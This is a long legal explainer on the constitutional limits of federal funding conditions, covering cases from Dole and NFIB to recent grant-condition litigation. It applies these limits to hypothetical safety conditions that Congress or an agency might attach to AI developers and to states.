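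Landor argued that the officers were the department's agents. Gorsuch answered that under ordinary contract law, an employer's broken promise does not make its employees liable to the other party. Landor also pointed out that federal money helped pay the officers' salaries. Gorsuch replied that if this were enough, Congress could regulate anyone who eventually received federal money, including university coaches and doctors in private practice.

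Landor's best precedent was a 2004 decision that upheld a federal law against bribing officials at organizations that receive federal funds. People who offer bribes have not agreed to any funding condition either. The majority held that Congress may punish them because bribery, theft and fraud drain the money itself. A suit over Landor's hair would protect the policy behind the condition rather than the money.

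The majority suggested that Congress could have required each officer, as a condition of the prison's funding, to sign a separate agreement accepting such lawsuits, or that it could have required Louisiana to pass its own law making the officers liable.

Justice Jackson, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, thought the majority had wrongly treated a law as an offer. In her view, Congress had passed this statute like any other, and the comparison with contracts was supposed to help judges interpret unclear text, not to limit what Congress could do with clear text. She also noted that the 19-year-old drinkers in *South Dakota v. Dole* had never agreed to the funding condition. The majority answered that South Dakota had to use its own lawmaking power to restrict them, while the religion law acted on Louisiana's officers directly.

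Jackson saw little practical value in that distinction, because prison officers know when they take the job that they must follow federal law and would learn nothing new from signing a form. She listed other federal laws that rely on personal penalties, such as civil fines for doctors at federally funded hospitals who negligently violate their duties in emergency care. She wrote that the decision might seriously weaken Congress or turn out to be "merely a bothersome statutory drafting guide".

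The trouble this rule causes will depend on how many signatures the government needs. In *The Conditions of Federal Funding After Landor*, McConnell warns that collecting consent from a large workforce may be impractical, and that some states may refuse the money instead. Samuel Bagenstos, the law professor whose work Jackson cited, told Michigan Law that the ruling will make it harder to achieve the purposes of many spending laws, because a state can act only through the people who work for it.

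The *Landor* rule applies only to spending laws, so Congress could still make an AI developer's executives personally liable through a direct mandate. An agency that has only a grant program must get the executives to agree to that liability.

### Why outsiders can rarely sue

The people a condition is meant to protect are usually not parties to the agreement. *Medina* concerned Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes, which the federal government and the states fund together. States that take part must let patients use any qualified provider willing to treat them. In 2018 South Carolina removed Planned Parenthood from its program because the group performs abortions. Planned Parenthood sued, along with Julie Edwards, a patient who wanted to keep going there.

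They relied on Section 1983, an 1871 law that lets people sue state officials for violating their federal rights. The Supreme Court ruled against them, 6 to 3. The usual remedy for a broken condition is to cut off funds, so a state that takes the money faces private lawsuits only if Congress clearly warned it. To give that warning, a law must grant rights to individuals in unmistakable terms, not merely benefit them.

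The Court contrasted the Medicaid rule with a federal law on nursing homes. That law lists "the right to choose a personal attending physician" under a heading about residents' rights. The Medicaid rule never mentions a right. It is paragraph 23 of 87 in a list of what a state's plan must contain, and a state can keep its funding if it complies "substantially" with the list.

The dissenters and the patient argued that private lawsuits were the only realistic way to enforce the rule, because the federal government lacks the staff and the will to withhold Medicaid money. The majority replied that funding cutoffs are a realistic remedy, that clinics can appeal their exclusion within the state, and that Congress can add a right to sue. Earlier conditions offer some support to each side. The government stopped or delayed payments to many segregated school districts in the 1960s, but state officials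 never believed it would withhold all their highway money over speeding.

Someone harmed by an AI company would have an even harder time suing than Edwards did, because Section 1983 covers only people who act with a state's authority. The funding law itself would ordinarily have to provide the right to sue, and a common way of writing conditions does not. In 2002 the Court considered a student's suit against a private university that had released his records, under a law providing that "no funds shall be made available" to schools with a policy of releasing records without consent. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Court read these words as an instruction to the Secretary of Education, which gave students no right of their own. A law providing that no funds shall go to developers that skip safety tests would have the same weakness.

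### Two draft conditions for AI

Suppose a federal agency offers an AI company $200 million toward training new models, and the agency's lawyers have drafted two versions of a safety condition.

The short version reads: "The recipient shall follow responsible AI practices."

The long version reads: "At least 30 days before the recipient releases any model it trains with this award, an outside evaluator that the agency has approved shall test whether the model can carry out the cyberattacks listed in Appendix A. The recipient shall send the agency the full results within 10 days of the test. If the recipient releases a model without meeting these terms, it shall repay 25 percent of the award."

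The short version, like "appropriate treatment" in *Pennhurst*, gives funding recipients little notice of what they must do. One company might think responsible practice means months of outside testing, while another might think publishing a page of principles is enough. If the agency later explained that it had wanted testing, the second company could object that this was a new condition, and the agency would have trouble recovering any money.

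The long version specifies what the company must do, by when, and that failure would cost it $50 million. The lawyers should still define "release", since the company might give an early version to 50 business customers and call it a trial. They should also settle whether an updated model counts as a new one. These gaps are like the missing baseline in the pandemic law, and a company looking for a way out would find them. Precision also has a drawback, because the company has to run only the test in the appendix. The long version would not require anyone to check whether the model is good at helping people make biological weapons.

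Either version of the condition binds the company that signs it. If an engineer releases a model early, the long version lets the agency recover $50 million from the company, but after *Landor* neither version makes the engineer personally liable. The agency could require the chief executive and the head of safety to sign separate agreements that make them answerable for the test report. Getting two signatures is much easier than getting one from every officer in a state prison system. Even without these agreements, Congress can punish an employee who fakes test results to obtain the money, because the fraud threatens federal funds.

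The cloud provider that rents computing power to the company will probably receive part of the $200 million. Receiving that money does not bind the provider to the award's conditions, for the same reason that the prison officers' salaries did not bind them. The agency could let the company spend the award only with providers that agree in writing to certain terms, such as keeping usage records and showing them to inspectors. A provider that refused would lose the business and face no other penalty.

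An affiliate, meaning another company under the same ownership, is also a separate party. If the recipient trains a model and its parent company releases it, the long version may not apply, because "the recipient" has released nothing. The agency could require the parent to sign too, or make the recipient promise that no affiliate will release the model before the test. The second approach makes the recipient liable for its parent's conduct, but a subsidiary with few assets may be unable to repay the funds.

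**The public.** Suppose the company skips the test, and criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. Neither version lets the hospital sue under the condition. The short one mentions only the recipient, and the long one sets out what the company owes the agency. Only Congress could change this, by writing the funding law to let anyone harmed by an untested release sue the recipient for damages. That wording would probably give clear notice, but the damages could far exceed $200 million, and a company with other sources of money would have a strong reason to turn the award down. Without such a law, the hospital could still sue the company for negligence under state law and offer the skipped test as evidence of carelessness.

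## Relatedness and coercion: how far a condition may reach

A funding condition can be unconstitutional even if it is clear and a state accepts it knowingly. Relatedness requires a reasonable connection between the condition and the purpose of the money. The ban on coercion rules out financial pressure so great that a state has no real choice but to accept.

A funding condition can violate the relatedness limit or the coercion limit without violating both. Suppose Congress took $1,000 of highway money from any state that refused to redesign its flag. No state would feel forced by so small a loss, but flags have nothing to do with roads. Now suppose Congress threatened to end all of a state's Medicaid money unless the state covered more patients. The condition and the money concern the same program, but few states could afford to refuse.

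### Relatedness

Since *Butler*, Congress has been able to spend on subjects it cannot regulate directly. If it could attach any condition to any payment, it could buy control over matters the Constitution leaves to the states. The Supreme Court wrote in 1992 that the spending power might then "render academic" the other limits on federal authority. The relatedness requirement is meant to prevent this by requiring each condition to relate to the program being funded.

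The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), which upheld the federal drinking-age act by a vote of 7 to 2. South Dakota let 19-year-olds buy beer with up to 3.2 percent alcohol. It relied mainly on the Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition and gave states broad control over liquor. The state argued that if the amendment stopped Congress from setting a drinking age, Congress could not use funding to get one either. Chief Justice Rehnquist rejected this argument, writing that Congress may use money to pursue goals it cannot pursue by command, as long as it does not pay states to violate the Constitution. A grant that required cruel and unusual punishment would be invalid, but a drinking age of 21 violates nobody's rights.

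Rehnquist reasoned that Congress pays for highways partly so that people can travel safely between states. A presidential commission had concluded in 1983 that differences in state drinking ages gave young people "an incentive to drink and drive", because they crossed the border to drink and then drove home. A uniform age would remove the reason for those trips, so the condition was "directly related" to safe interstate travel. South Dakota had not seriously argued otherwise, and the Court declined to say how weak a connection could be before a condition failed.

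Justice O'Connor accepted the relatedness rule but thought the majority had applied it carelessly. She objected that the condition stopped teenagers from drinking even when they had no plans to drive, yet did not address people over 21, who accounted for 84 percent of alcohol-related highway deaths according to one senator. Congress could insist that a highway it paid for be safe, she wrote, but if a loose link to road safety were enough, it could regulate almost anything. It could even make a state move its capital, on the theory that government offices should be near an interstate. The government's lawyer had conceded that a grant could not depend on a state giving up one house of its legislature.

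O'Connor wanted a stricter test, which she took from a brief by the National Conference of State Legislatures. Under that test, a requirement counts as a condition only if it specifies how the recipient should spend the money. Any other requirement is a regulation, which is valid only if Congress has the power to regulate that subject directly. So Congress could set safety standards for the roads it funds, but a minimum drinking age would need another source of authority.

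The majority's looser approach has lasted. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never struck down a condition for lack of relatedness, and appeals courts require little. The Ninth Circuit requires only that a condition "bear some relationship" to the purpose of the spending. In 2000 the Tenth Circuit let Congress tie cash assistance for poor families to how a state collects child support, because both help low-income families. Justice Thomas has suggested a stricter test, an "obvious, simple, and direct relation", but the Court has not adopted it.

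The relatedness requirement has done more to limit conditions written by agencies. In 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island rejected immigration conditions that the Department of Homeland Security had attached to all its grants, including those for disaster relief, fire safety and dam safety. In 2026 a court in Illinois rejected an immigration condition on grants meant to improve cooperation between police and local communities. The judge reasoned that making local officers help with immigration enforcement would probably damage that cooperation. A court could reject an AI condition for the same reasons if an agency attached it to every grant it makes, or if it worked against Congress's purpose for the money.

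### Why Congress cannot simply give the order

The coercion limit exists because Congress may not command state legislatures. The Constitution reserves to the states the powers it does not give to Congress. In a 1992 decision on radioactive waste, the Supreme Court let Congress offer states money for meeting disposal deadlines but held that it could not compel them to solve the problem. In 1997 the Court added that Congress cannot make states run a federal regulatory program. In 2018 it applied the rule to orders that forbid states to pass laws.

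An offer of money differs from an order because the state can refuse it. If refusing would ruin the state's finances, the offer works much like the kind of order that the Constitution forbids.

### From *Steward Machine* to *NFIB*

The Supreme Court first considered the problem in *Steward Machine Company v. Davis* (1937), a case about unemployment insurance. The Social Security Act of 1935 taxed employers, but if their state had an approved unemployment program, they could subtract what they paid into the state's fund, up to 90 percent of the federal tax. An employer that owed $1,000 could pay $900 to its state's fund and $100 to Washington. In a state with no program, the whole $1,000 went to Washington, and the state's workers got no unemployment fund in return.

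An employer sued, arguing that Congress was driving states to pass laws. The Court upheld the act by 5 to 4. Justice Cardozo accepted that pressure can at some point turn into "compulsion", but he thought that every tax break with a condition is "in some measure a temptation" and that treating temptation as coercion would create "endless difficulties". He also took into account that more than 10 million people had often been out of work and that the states had been unable to provide enough relief alone.

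Fifty years later, Rehnquist relied on Cardozo's reasoning in *Dole*. South Dakota stood to lose 5 percent of certain highway funds, which the U.S. Supreme Court called "relatively mild encouragement". The state pointed out how many other states had given in, but Rehnquist answered that a condition does not become unconstitutional just because it works.

The Court first found a federal law coercive in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (*NFIB*, 2012). Pasachoff (2013), in *Conditional Spending After NFIB v. Sebelius*, notes that coercion had until then been only a theoretical possibility. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 expanded Medicaid to cover many more low-income adults. A state that refused the expansion could lose its existing Medicaid money as well as the new money.

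Seven justices, in two opinions, held that this threat was unconstitutionally coercive. Appeals courts generally follow the narrower opinion, which Chief Justice Roberts wrote for himself and Justices Breyer and Kagan. Roberts compared the threat to a "gun to the head", partly because of the size of the loss. Federal Medicaid money made up more than 10 percent of most states' total revenue, while the highway money at stake in *Dole* was less than 0.5 percent of South Dakota's budget.

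Roberts also thought the expansion was really a new health program, although Congress had written it as a change to the old one. States had joined Medicaid knowing that Congress could "alter" or "amend" it, but they could hardly have expected so large a change. He used the clear notice rule from *Pennhurst* to help explain why the pressure was unfair.

The Court left the Medicaid expansion in place and removed only the threat to withhold states' existing funds, as the Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* explains. A state could then turn down the expansion and keep the Medicaid program it already had.

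### How lower courts measure pressure

Judges now place a disputed condition somewhere between *Dole* and *NFIB*. The Congressional Research Service identifies three factors in their decisions:

- **Existing money and new demands.** A condition is more suspect if it attaches to money that states already receive and changes the kind of program they agreed to run. In 2014 the First Circuit upheld a part of the Affordable Care Act that made states maintain their existing Medicaid coverage, because it created no new program.
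- **Threats to separate programs.** A condition is also more suspect if breaking it would cost the recipient money from other significant grants. In 2025 a federal court in California ruled for faculty at a public university that could have lost research contracts, student aid, and Medicare and Medicaid payments together.
- **Share of the budget.** In 2020 the Second Circuit upheld a condition on a police grant because the loss was too small a part of state and city budgets to count as compulsion. The year before, a court in New York had struck down a health department rule that put "literally all" of the states' federal health funding at risk.

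Some courts doubt that the coercion limit applies when a condition governs only how a state spends federal money. The Fifth Circuit has reasoned that such a condition simply ensures that the money serves the purpose Congress chose. If Congress funded AI systems for state benefits offices, for example, it could probably require states to test them first without facing a serious coercion claim. Requiring a state to pass a law that binds private AI developers goes further and invites closer review.

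Companies may be unable to use the coercion limit. A group of nursing homes tried to when it challenged federal rules on the arbitration agreements that residents sign, arguing that the homes depended on Medicare and Medicaid. In 2020 a federal judge in Arkansas ruled that the homes had chosen to depend on these programs, and that nothing in *NFIB* concerned conditions on private parties. The Eighth Circuit upheld the ruling on other grounds, though it seemed to agree about *NFIB*.

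The difference exists because Congress can usually regulate a business directly. If it uses money to press a company into something it could have ordered, it has not gotten around any limit that protects states. An AI company that came to rely on federal electricity could therefore struggle to win by showing that it had no real choice. The argument may still help the company dispute an agency's authority to impose a condition. In 2016 a judge in Mississippi, deciding whether an agency had the authority to issue a similar rule, relied on a finding that nursing homes depended so heavily on federal money that the rule amounted to a ban on the agreements.

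The relatedness requirement, like the clear notice requirement, appears to protect companies as well as states. Public universities are a harder case because they are part of state government. The Fifth Circuit has applied the coercion test to Louisiana State University, and the California court applied it to the university there. That test might not protect a private university.

### Three AI conditions

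Suppose Congress wants every state to require large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Congress describes the required law in enough detail to give states clear notice, and is considering three ways to pay for it. One state has $20 billion a year in revenue, including $800 million in federal highway money and $4 billion in federal Medicaid money.

| Condition | What the state loses each year if it refuses | Share of its revenue |
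|---|---|---|
| Withhold 5 percent of highway money | $40 million that it already receives | 0.2 percent |
| Withhold all Medicaid money | $4 billion that it already receives | 20 percent |
| Limit a new data-center grid fund to states with the law | $100 million that it has never received | 0.5 percent |

The highway condition would almost certainly pass the coercion test. It adds a new demand to existing funding, but so did the drinking-age act, and the loss here is 0.2 percent of revenue.

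The condition is weakest on relatedness. The government could argue that AI now drives cars and might soon run traffic signals, so incident reports would help states prevent crashes. But the required law would also cover incidents in which a chatbot helped someone commit fraud or a model helped a hacker break into a bank. The government could reply that the drinking-age act also reached teenagers who never drove. That reply has some force, because the majority in *Dole* tolerated a poor fit.

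But the border trips in *Dole* took place on the roads, and a commission had studied the danger. Most AI incidents would have no connection to the roads. A judge who asks only for "some relationship" might uphold the condition, especially if Congress had held hearings on AI failures in vehicles. A judge closer to O'Connor's view would compare it to requiring a state to move its capital. This could be the first condition that the Supreme Court strikes down for lack of relatedness.

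Congress could fix much of the problem by requiring reports only about AI in vehicles and traffic systems. Courts would probably uphold that version, but it would not cover the cyberattacks and biological threats that worry many safety advocates most.

The Medicaid condition would very likely fail because all three factors point toward coercion. It attaches a new kind of demand to money that states have relied on for decades. It threatens an independent program to get an AI law passed, whereas the threat in *NFIB* at least concerned Medicaid coverage. The threatened loss is 20 percent of the state's revenue, twice the level Roberts mentioned.

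Congress could try to show relatedness by pointing to AI tools in hospitals, but this would not make the condition less coercive. A court that followed *NFIB* would probably remove the penalty and leave Medicaid intact. States could then ignore the reporting requirement without losing Medicaid funds, so the threat would gain Congress nothing.

If Congress withheld only 1 percent of the state's Medicaid money, the coercion argument would be weaker, because the state would lose $40 million, the same amount as under the highway condition. The main dispute would then be whether AI incident reports are related closely enough to health care for poor people. A requirement limited to incidents in hospitals and clinics would have a good chance of being upheld.

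A new grid fund would be legally the safest of the three. A state that refused the condition would keep all its current federal funding, and states would know about the condition from the start. The fund would pay for the power lines and substations that data centers need, and developers train and run AI models in those centers. Congress could reasonably say that it wants to support the growth of AI only in states that track the harm it does.

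Judges could still disagree about whether the condition is related to the fund, because the fund pays for power lines and an incident report about a chatbot has little to do with the electricity that ran it. The connection would be weaker if most of the money improved service for homes and ordinary businesses. It would be stronger if the required law covered only models that run in the data centers the fund supports, or if developers had to report incidents that affected the grid. Even this fund's condition would fail O'Connor's test, because a reporting law does not specify how to spend the grid money and Congress cannot directly order a legislature to pass one. But no majority of the Court has adopted her test.

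Congress could also lose this legal advantage later. If the fund grew to $2 billion a year for this state, and after ten years Congress demanded that states also license AI developers, the state would by then be relying on money worth 10 percent of its present revenue. The new demand would look much more like the Medicaid expansion. The same would be true if Congress paid for the fund by closing an older energy program that states already used. Roberts disregarded Congress's label for the Medicaid expansion, and other judges could likewise decide that a fund Congress called new was really a continuation of an old one.

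The grid fund gives Congress less leverage than the Medicaid condition would. A state with few data centers could turn it down and lose almost nothing. A state that wants to attract AI companies might also worry that a reporting law would drive them elsewhere. A small penalty was enough to get states to raise the drinking age, but in that case Congress withheld money they were already counting on.

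### Whether the coercion line is workable

Critics of the coercion limit can quote Cardozo's warning about "endless difficulties". The Supreme Court has never said where, between the small loss of funds in *Dole* and the very large one in *NFIB*, a condition becomes coercive. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *South Dakota v. Dole* notes that the Court accepted the loss of 5 percent of highway money without suggesting what percentage would be too much. *NFIB* did not set a percentage either. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit wrote that the line "lies somewhere between *Dole* and *NFIB*".

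The examples are also hard to compare. In 2020 the Fifth Circuit considered a condition that could have cost Louisiana State University just under 10 percent of its funding, and found it closer to *Dole*. The court compared that loss with Medicaid at "over 20%" of the average state's budget, but that figure includes the states' own spending on Medicaid. The federal money alone was the "more than 10 percent" that Roberts emphasized, which is much closer to the share the university could have lost.

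Measuring coercion by budget share can also produce strange results. Suppose two states would each lose $1 billion. One collects $50 billion a year and would lose 2 percent. The other has cut its taxes, collects $8 billion and would lose 12.5 percent. The second state has a much better claim of coercion, partly because it chose to cut taxes. The Arkansas judge held nursing homes responsible for depending on federal money, but the coercion test does not treat states that way. The test also gives Congress the least control over the programs it funds most generously.

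The best argument for leaving the limit uncertain is that courts often judge degrees of pressure without a formula, as when they decide whether someone made a will or contract under undue influence. The two other factors do not require a percentage, because a judge can usually tell whether a state was already receiving the money and whether it came from a separate program. A fixed limit would also be easier to exploit. If the Court allowed penalties of up to 5 percent, Congress could set them at 4.9 percent in several programs at once. An uncertain limit gives Congress a reason to stay well below it.

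This reply works better for Congress than for the states. Congress can avoid most of the uncertainty by offering new money or withholding a small share of existing funding. But a state that stands to lose 3 or 4 percent of its revenue cannot know whether the threat is lawful, and it may have to risk the money to find out. The states' record in court before 2012 is not encouraging. Baker (2013) cites several scholars who found that the limits in *Dole* had little effect in the courts, and *NFIB* is still the only case in which the Supreme Court has found a funding condition coercive.

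## Conditions written by agencies, and how they are fought in court

The relatedness and coercion limits leave Congress a lot of room to set conditions. An agency has much less, because it can attach only the conditions Congress has authorized. This matters for AI because the first broad safety condition might well come from an agency, or from a president's order to one.

### Where an agency's power comes from

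A president can sometimes act without Congress, for example in commanding the armed forces, but the Ninth Circuit has held that presidents have no such power over spending, according to the Congressional Research Service. An executive order telling an agency to add a condition therefore gives the agency no new authority. The agency's lawyers still have to find that authority in the law that created the grant or in another statute.

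Recipients usually make this argument under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside actions that exceed the agency's statutory authority or are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Some courts add that an unauthorized condition violates the separation of powers, since the agency is doing Congress's job. In 2024, the Supreme Court also told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

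Agencies still win when the statute authorizes the condition. During the pandemic, the Secretary of Health and Human Services required hospitals that take Medicare or Medicaid money to vaccinate their staff. The Supreme Court allowed the requirement in 2022 because Congress had let the secretary set requirements that the secretary "finds necessary in the interest of the health and safety" of patients.

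### The fight over police grants

The longest dispute over delegated authority concerns the Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant (Byrne JAG) program, the main source of federal criminal justice money for states and cities. It is a formula grant, but states still have to apply for it.

In 2017 the Justice Department added three immigration conditions, which New York and other recipients describe in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2020). Recipients had to tell federal officials, on request, when they would release a noncitizen from custody. They had to let federal agents into jails and police stations to question suspected noncitizens. They also had to certify that they complied with Section 1373, which forbids states and cities from restricting the sharing of immigration information with federal authorities. Several cities that limit their cooperation with immigration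 enforcement sued.

The argument over the certificate was about a few words in the Byrne JAG statute, which requires each applicant to certify, "in a form acceptable to the Attorney General", that it will comply with the program's rules and "all other applicable Federal laws". The department said Section 1373 was an applicable law because it applies to cities.

The First, Third and Seventh Circuits disagreed. They read "applicable" laws as those that apply to the grant or to recipients in their role as recipients, and Section 1373 mentions neither grants nor federal money. Under the department's reading, the Attorney General could have made police money depend on compliance with any federal law that binds cities, including laws on wages and pollution.

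The department defended the other two conditions with a 2006 amendment that mentions "special conditions on all grants" and "priority purposes for formula grants". In *Los Angeles v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit agreed that the amendment gave the department power, but held that a special condition must respond to something particular about a recipient. For example, the department might demand extra reports from a city with poor accounting. It could not use the phrase to impose the same two conditions on every recipient.

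In its first ruling, *City of Chi. v. Sessions* (2018), the Seventh Circuit also noted that Congress had repeatedly refused to tie funding to local immigration policies. In its second, *City of Chicago v. Barr*, by Rovner (2020), the court considered both the 2017 and 2018 conditions and found violations of the statute and the separation of powers. The First Circuit concluded more briefly that the department's "reach exceeds its grasp".

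New York, six other states and New York City lost in *New York v. United States Department of Justice* (2020), where the Second Circuit upheld all three conditions. The court read "form" to cover what a certificate says as well as how it looks, and "applicable" to include laws that apply to the applicant. Taken alone, "applicable" can have that meaning, but the weakness of this reading is that it lets the Attorney General add almost any federal law to the certificate.

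The losing side asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement. Before the Court ruled, a new administration took office and the department agreed to drop the conditions. The parties withdrew the case in March 2021, and New York's Attorney General announced the return of more than $30 million. The Supreme Court has never decided which reading is right, so the Second Circuit's decision still stands in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

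Congress could easily have avoided this dispute by writing the condition into law. It did so in 2025, when it provided new money for certain Byrne JAG purposes and explicitly required states and cities to comply with Section 1373 to be eligible. That requirement applies only to the money in that law. When the Justice Department attached similar immigration conditions to its ordinary police and juvenile justice grants in 2026, a group of states sued. On November 4, 2026, Chief Judge John McConnell of the federal court in Rhode Island permanently barred the department from enforcing the conditions against those states (Knapp 2026, *Federal judge blocks Trump administration from tying police grants to immigration enforcement*). The government still has time to appeal.

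### Transport, emergency and housing grants

From early 2025 the Trump administration tried the same method on a much larger scale. In April Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told recipients of transport money that they had to cooperate with immigration enforcement. A group of states sued in Rhode Island less than three weeks later. On November 4, 2025 Judge McConnell ruled for them, finding that the condition "is not at all reasonably related" to the grants, which Congress had approved for transportation (Land Line, *Immigration enforcement can’t be tied to DOT funding, court says*). The Justice Department filed a notice of appeal in January 2026 and then dropped it, so the ruling is final. It covers both formula and discretionary grants, according to ENR's *DOJ Abandons Appeal Cementing Ruling on DOT Grant Conditions*.

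The fight over emergency grants has lasted longer because the government persisted after losing. On September 24, 2025, in the Rhode Island case *State of Illinois v. Federal Emergency Management Agency*, Smith permanently barred the Department of Homeland Security from enforcing its immigration conditions against the states that sued. The department left the conditions in its award documents and added a clause saying they would take effect at once if a higher court lifted the ban. In October, Smith ordered it to comply.

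The government dropped its appeal on September 1, 2026, according to ILRC, a legal group that works for immigrants. It then put nearly identical conditions on its grants for the 2026 fiscal year. On November 9 the court ruled that its earlier judgment blocked those too, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta Blocks Trump Administration’s Latest Attempt* (2026). The office helped lead the winning side, so its account may favor that side, but the order itself is a matter of record.

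Outside immigration, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) planned to withhold 20 percent of certain counterterrorism grants from places that refused to change how they run elections. On September 28, 2026, Judge Amir Ali ruled for the cities and counties that challenged the plan. He wrote that Congress created the grants to help prevent and respond to terrorism, and that the election changes did neither. Klasfeld (2026), in *Trump can't hold terror funds 'hostage' to coerce election reforms*, puts the money at stake at $200 million.

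The most useful ruling for anyone drafting a condition came from the Ninth Circuit on August 25, 2026. McKeown (2026), in *County of King v. Turner*, wrote for a divided panel. The case concerned transport grants and housing department grants for homeless people, which 31 cities, counties and local agencies had already won when the new terms arrived in early 2025. The court considered four kinds of condition:

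- **Discrimination.** Recipients had to certify that none of their programs broke federal antidiscrimination law. The court allowed this for programs that receive federal money. It rejected the rest, because the civil rights statute gives agencies power only over the program they fund.
- **Fraud penalties.** Recipients had to agree in advance that obeying antidiscrimination law was "material" to payment. The word matters under the False Claims Act, which triples the damages for lying to the government to get money. Normally the government has to prove that a lie could have influenced its decision to pay. The court held that an agency may not write that proof into the grant.
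- **Use of the money.** Recipients could not use housing grants to promote "gender ideology", abortion or illegal immigration.
- **Immigration checks.** Recipients had to verify people's status through a federal database or an "equivalent" that nobody had defined. The law gives the power to write verification rules to the Attorney General, not to the housing department.

To defend the limits on use, the government relied on a catch-all clause in the housing statute. The statute lists seven duties of recipients, such as reporting progress and keeping proper accounts, and then requires them to comply with "such other terms and conditions as the Secretary may establish" to run the program in "an effective and efficient manner". The court read this eighth duty in light of the first seven, much as "dogs, cats, horses, cattle, and other animals" suggests other animals of the same sort. So the secretary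 could add terms that help the program house people, but could not use the clause to pursue unrelated goals.

Judge Bumatay dissented from most of this. In his view, the department could reasonably decide that spending on political causes takes money away from housing, and judges should leave that choice to elected officials. This is a fair point about money that leaves the program, but the conditions also covered side effects of work that Congress had approved. McKeown gave the example of a case manager who calls a transgender client by a chosen name while finding that person a bed. The housing law permits this, yet the recipient might have lost its grant over it.

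In the ongoing case, the Ninth Circuit upheld most of a preliminary injunction, an order that protects the recipients while the trial court decides the case, and sent it back to that court to narrow its terms on discrimination. The government has also appealed a separate injunction that covers more local governments.

### A lawsuit from the recipient's side

A recipient can sue once a new condition puts its award or conditional award at risk, without waiting for the agency to cut off its funding. In *King County*, the government said it would enforce the discrimination terms only against conduct that was already illegal. The court answered that it had to judge the words of the condition, not a promise about how the agency would use them.

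A housing grant's terms become enforceable when the recipient signs or begins to draw the money. A city that objects only after signing is bound by the condition, at least until a court removes it.

In its complaint, the recipient usually argues that the agency had no authority under the statute, that it gave no sensible reason for the condition, and that the condition violates the limits of the Spending Clause, including the requirement of clear notice. Judges tend to start with the statute and stop there if they can. The Ninth Circuit did so in *King County*, leaving the constitutional claims for later.

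A full trial takes too long for a recipient with salaries to pay, so most ask for a preliminary injunction. They have to show that they will probably win, that they will probably suffer harm that money cannot repair later, and that an injunction is fair and in the public interest. Losing a grant can count as such harm because a court cannot award damages under the APA, so a city may never recover the money.

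The Ninth Circuit described the recipients' position as a "Hobson's choice". If they signed, they would have to pay for changes and could not recover the cost. Many did not have access to the immigration database. If they refused, they would lose money they had already budgeted. Bumatay thought the harm was speculative because the recipients had not shown how much of their money went to anything the conditions prohibited.

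The local governments in *King County* sued on May 2, 2025 and won an injunction on June 3. The appeal took nearly 15 months more. King County says it received close to $165 million in that time because of the case. The process is supposed to let recipients keep running their programs during litigation, as it did here.

Chicago won an order against a freeze on federal money for sheltering migrants, but almost three months later the government had still not settled the city's requests for reimbursement. In February 2026 the judge found that the government had violated the order (Tan, OConnell and Opheim, 2025, *City of Chicago v. Department of Homeland Security*).

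An agency can also move the money somewhere else. Five days after the states won the emergency grant case, the Department of Homeland Security cut their awards, explaining only that it had adjusted them "per DHS directive". The states sued again. According to Law360, a judge froze $233 million on the day the department's authority to award it was due to expire. If the judge had acted a day later, the states might have won the case with no money left to collect. *State of Illinois v. Federal Emergency Management Agency* (LaLonde, 2026) reports that the court later ordered the department to restore the funds and that the government's appeal ended in May 2026. That July, the states filed another lawsuit over new FEMA conditions.

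Who benefits from a court victory depends on the order. The police grant ruling protects only the states that sued. In the transport case, the judge told the department to remove the condition from all its future agreements and to notify recipients (Arun, Shuchart and Tan, 2025, *State of California v. United States Department of Transportation*). Where an order covers only the plaintiffs, an agency can lose in court and still impose the condition on everyone who did not sue. A small city or college may decide that signing is cheaper than hiring lawyers.

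### Two courts for one dispute

A recipient that has already lost its grant must also find the right court. Federal district courts hear APA cases, but an older law, the Tucker Act, sends claims for money under a contract with the United States to the Court of Federal Claims. A grant agreement looks a lot like a contract, so the government argues that a suit over a terminated grant belongs there.

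The Supreme Court largely accepted this in *Department of Education v. California* (2025). A district court had ordered the department to resume payments on education grants it had ended. The justices put that order on hold because they concluded that the district court probably had no power to order the payments.

A few months later the Court split on a harder case, *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025). The NIH had issued internal guidance on which research to stop funding, and had then terminated grants. Four justices wanted to send the whole dispute to the Court of Federal Claims, and four wanted to leave it all in the district court. Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote. In her view, as Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Stays District Court Order Vacating NIH Grant Terminations* explains, the district court could review the guidance, but challenges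 to the terminations had to go to the Court of Federal Claims.

Suppose an agency awards a university $10 million for AI research. The university has spent $4 million, and the agency has reimbursed $3 million of it. The agency then announces that every recipient must let outside evaluators test all its models. The university refuses, and the agency ends the grant.

Under Barrett's approach, the university can ask a district court to strike down the new policy, but it probably has to go to the Court of Federal Claims for the $1 million it has already spent. The other $6 million is harder to get because the district court probably cannot order the agency to restore the grant. The Court of Federal Claims can award damages, but according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, it cannot order the government to keep funding a project or protect the funding while the case goes on. The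 university's laboratory might therefore close before the university wins in both courts.

A plaintiff may also have to choose which court to sue in first. A law known as Section 1500 limits the Court of Federal Claims' power to hear a claim that the plaintiff is already pursuing in another court. MSLaw concludes that the health researchers would need to withdraw their existing APA claims before suing in the Court of Federal Claims.

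Lower courts have not agreed on where the line falls. In March 2026, the First Circuit ruled that the administration's broad 2025 pause on federal funding was unlawful, but that the trial judge could not order the government to pay the states the withheld money. Feldesman warns in *Another Federal Court Kicks Grant Terminations to Court of Federal Claims* (2026) that the Court of Federal Claims may be unable to repair the harm. The administration had withdrawn the memo announcing the pause and said the case was over, but Chief Judge Barron replied that the states were challenging the directive, "not the piece of paper that contained it", according to Bloomberg Government's *Halt on White House Spending Freeze Upheld by First Circuit* (2026).

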